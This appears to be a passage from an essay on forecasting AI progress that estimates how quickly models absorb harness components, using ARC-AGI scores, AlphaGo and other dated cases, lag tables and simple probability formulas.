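Harnesses probably matter more to the early part of METR's trend. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR also warned that the new set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. For the strongest models, a shortage of long tasks may therefore cause more error than the choice of harness.

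### GPT-4o and o3 on ARC-AGI

The first ARC-AGI benchmark is a past case for testing these positions. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o alone scored 5%. In June 2024, after about six days of work, Greenblatt raised its score to 50% on 100 puzzles from the public test set with a four-step harness.

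1. The harness shows GPT-4o the puzzle as an image and in several text formats, such as lists of connected shapes. The text is necessary because the model misreads colours in all but small grids.
2. A prompt with handwritten examples of careful reasoning asks the model to write a Python program that carries out the rule. The harness collects about 5,000 programs for each puzzle.
3. The harness runs the programs on the puzzle's examples and selects 12 promising ones that still make mistakes. It shows the model what each one produced and collects about 3,000 corrected versions.
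4. The programs that get every example right vote on the answer, and the harness submits the three most popular.

With the earliest prompts and 1,024 programs per puzzle, the system scored 25%. Better prompts and grid descriptions raised this to 30%, and combining about 5,000 programs from all the prompts raised it to 37%. The corrections added the last 13 points, bringing the score to 50%. This human design work replaced a great deal of computation. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the earliest prompts.

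One reader thought the result was hardly evidence of progress toward general AI, because a person had studied the benchmark and devised the method. Another thought developers could distil the programs into the model, which could then solve puzzles without running Python. Greenblatt gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would do substantially better on the benchmark.

Six months later OpenAI announced o3. The table shows the main scores from that period. The figures for o1 and for Jeremy Berman's system come from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, and the 43% comes from an ARC Prize report on o1.

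| Model | Help around the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| o1-preview and o1 | None reported | At most 32% |
| GPT-4o | Greenblatt's harness with 2,048 programs per puzzle | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Berman's harness, which evolved solutions and ran code | 53% |
| o3, preview version | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3, preview version | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |

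A forecaster who had dismissed Greenblatt's 50% as human engineering would have been wrong about this benchmark within six months. But the o3 result was not purely native. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested one without that training. The system still drew several samples for each puzzle, as Greenblatt's did. Even with six samples, a puzzle cost about $26, compared with roughly $5 for a person. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

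The model had taken over the work of the handwritten prompts, grid descriptions and Python programs, but larger size alone would probably not have achieved this. Greenblatt had expected scale, with suitable tools and harnesses, to solve the benchmark. ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models without trained reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. A forecast based only on growing compute would have predicted too long a lag because it left out the new training method.

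Native scores on an old benchmark can also exaggerate general ability. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's usual colour code, in which 3 means green, while solving an ARC puzzle whose prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

### Lags in the dated cases

The table lists the dated cases from the earlier histories and others from the ARC benchmarks. Some dates are publication dates, so the true lags may differ by a few months.

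| Milestone | Component | With it | Without it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% on ARC-AGI-3 | Provider's memory features | July 2026 | September 2026 | 1 month |
| 36% on ARC-AGI-3 | Symbolica's harness | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| 50% on ARC-AGI-1 | Greenblatt's harness | June 2024 | December 2024 | 6 months |
| 28 points at the olympiad | Human translation into Lean | July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months |
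| Beating Lee Sedol, or the program that did | Human games, tactical features and rollouts | March 2016 | October 2017 | 19 months |
| Superhuman chess and shogi through self-play | Exact rules inside the search | December 2017 | November 2019 | 23 months |
| Fan Hui's level at Go | Tree search in play | October 2015 | October 2017 | 24 months |
| 20% on ARC-AGI-1 | Search with hand-written operations | 2020 | 2024 | About 4 years |
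| Grandmaster-level chess or better | Search in play | 1997 | 2024 | About 27 years |
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Provider's memory features | September 2026 | Not shown by December 2026 | More than 3 months |
| AlphaGo Lee's level at Go | Tree search in play | March 2016 | Not reached in October 2017 | More than 19 months |
| Human-level Diplomacy with negotiation | Planner and message filters | 2022 | Not shown by 2025 | More than 2 years |
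| AlphaFold 2's accuracy | Alignments and table of pairs | 2020 | Not reached by SimpleFold in 2025 | More than 4 years |

Several of these comparisons are loose, especially those for chess and ARC-AGI-3. The Symbolica figure comes from lairv's forum post in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* and presumably refers to the public games.

The two completed rows for ARC-AGI-1 show how much the lag depends on when people built the harness. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, when language models could solve almost none of these puzzles. Models took about four years to match that score. Greenblatt started with a model that could already write thousands of nearly correct programs, and the lag was six months. Developers tend to build harnesses around models that almost succeed, which makes short lags more likely.

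The median of the nine completed lags is 19 months, but completed cases alone make absorption look too fast because they leave out slow cases that haven't finished. Suppose a constant fraction of the remaining components is absorbed each year, so that half are gone within three years. Two years after the components are built, 37% will have disappeared, and the median lag among those will be about 11 months, less than a third of the true three-year median. Estimates for language-model harnesses are particularly prone to this error because most of these harnesses are only a few years old.

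Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each unfinished case up to the last date anyone checked it. Applied to all 13 rows, it raises the median from 19 months to 23. But the method can't correct for cases that nobody wrote about, and it assumes that the unfinished cases will continue much as the others did, when some of those components may never be absorbed.

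### From a lag to a probability

The forecast therefore needs two numbers. Let a be the chance that models will ever reach the milestone without the component, and let m be the median lag in the cases where they do. If absorption happens at a steady rate, the chance of native success within t years is

P(t) = a(1 − 2^(−t/m)).

As a hypothetical example, suppose m is 1.5 years and the forecast looks three years ahead. Three years is two median lags, so by then models will have absorbed three-quarters of the components they will ever absorb. The chance of native success is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, if a is 0.8, and 30% if a is 0.4.

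| Years ahead | a = 0.8, m = 1.5 | a = 0.4, m = 1.5 | a = 0.8, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 17% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 6 | 75% | 38% | 60% |

If a native result would have counted in full, the discount is 1 − P(t). With a at 0.8 and m at 1.5 years, the discount falls from 70% for a forecast one year ahead to 25% for one six years ahead. Halving a and doubling m have almost the same effect on the one-year forecast. Over six years, halving a raises the discount much more, because most slow components have time to disappear and permanent ones remain. Long-range forecasters should therefore worry more about how many past components never disappeared than about how quickly the others did.

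The estimate should also change as time passes without absorption. After s years, the chance that it will ever happen falls to

a·2^(−s/m) / (1 − a + a·2^(−s/m)).

With the same inputs and an initial a of 0.8, three years without absorption reduce the chance to 50%.

A milestone may also depend on several components. If each of three components has a 60% chance of disappearing within three years, independently of the others, the chance that all three will be gone by then is about 22%. If one improvement in the model removes all three together, the chance is 60%. The o3 case was closer to the second pattern, since a single new model replaced the prompts, the grid descriptions and the Python programs.

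### Estimating the chance of absorption

If k out of n similar components were absorbed, a simple estimate of a is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula initially assumes that every value of a is equally likely, so a few successes can't produce an estimate of 100%. It also assumes that past cases are independent and similar to the new one.

People often remember AlphaGo's human games and the olympiad translators as two components that disappeared. Under Laplace's rule of succession, two absorptions in two cases give a probability of 3/4, or 75%. The wider table of fates in the earlier histories has 14 rows with a clear outcome, and five of them show full absorption, so the same rule gives 6/16, or 38%. With m at 1.5 years, the chance of native success within three years is 56% based on the famous cases and 28% based on the wider table.

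Counting the two partly absorbed components as successes would raise the second estimate of a to 50%. Even if the cases were independent, the 90% range would be 37% to 98% for the two famous cases and 19% to 58% for the wider table. The table is not a random sample either, so 38% is only a starting point that a forecaster should adjust for the component in question.

If a program can check a task's answers inexpensively, *a* should be higher. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, including formal proofs, and contrasted them with video editing, where judging a single decision takes expensive human feedback. Later evidence fits this distinction. In an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research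 fully. The verifier itself may remain in use, as Lean did.

The estimate should also be higher if the harness produces good training data. Greenblatt's harness could have supplied thousands of puzzles paired with programs that solved them, and AlphaGo Zero's search supplied better moves for the network to imitate. A harness gives developers little to train on if it seldom succeeds, or if it mainly provides information that the model will not have later, as in the web-navigation experiment.

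The effect of generality is less clear. The ARC Prize Foundation expects general ideas to end up inside models, and developers have more reason to train in a component that many customers use. A task-specific component can still become unnecessary without anyone aiming for that. Symbolica said its harness was not specific to ARC-AGI-3, but Chollet replied in lairv's thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that its prompts showed it was. Astra passed Symbolica's score about five months later without that harness, so specificity did not prevent a short lag. The more serious problem is that success with task-specific components is weak evidence of ability on other tasks, so a forecast about broad ability should discount that success heavily even when a is high.

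To see how much these features could matter, suppose that each favourable one doubles the odds of absorption and each unfavourable one halves them. These factors are also invented. Starting from a = 0.4, a rises to 0.84 for a general component for formal mathematics, with a proof checker and plenty of successful attempts to train on. Its chance of native success within three years is 63%. For a specialised component for writing business plans, with no verifier and little useful training data, a falls to 0.08 and the three-year chance is 6%. The real difference is probably smaller because the features overlap. For example, a verifier often makes it possible to collect good training data.
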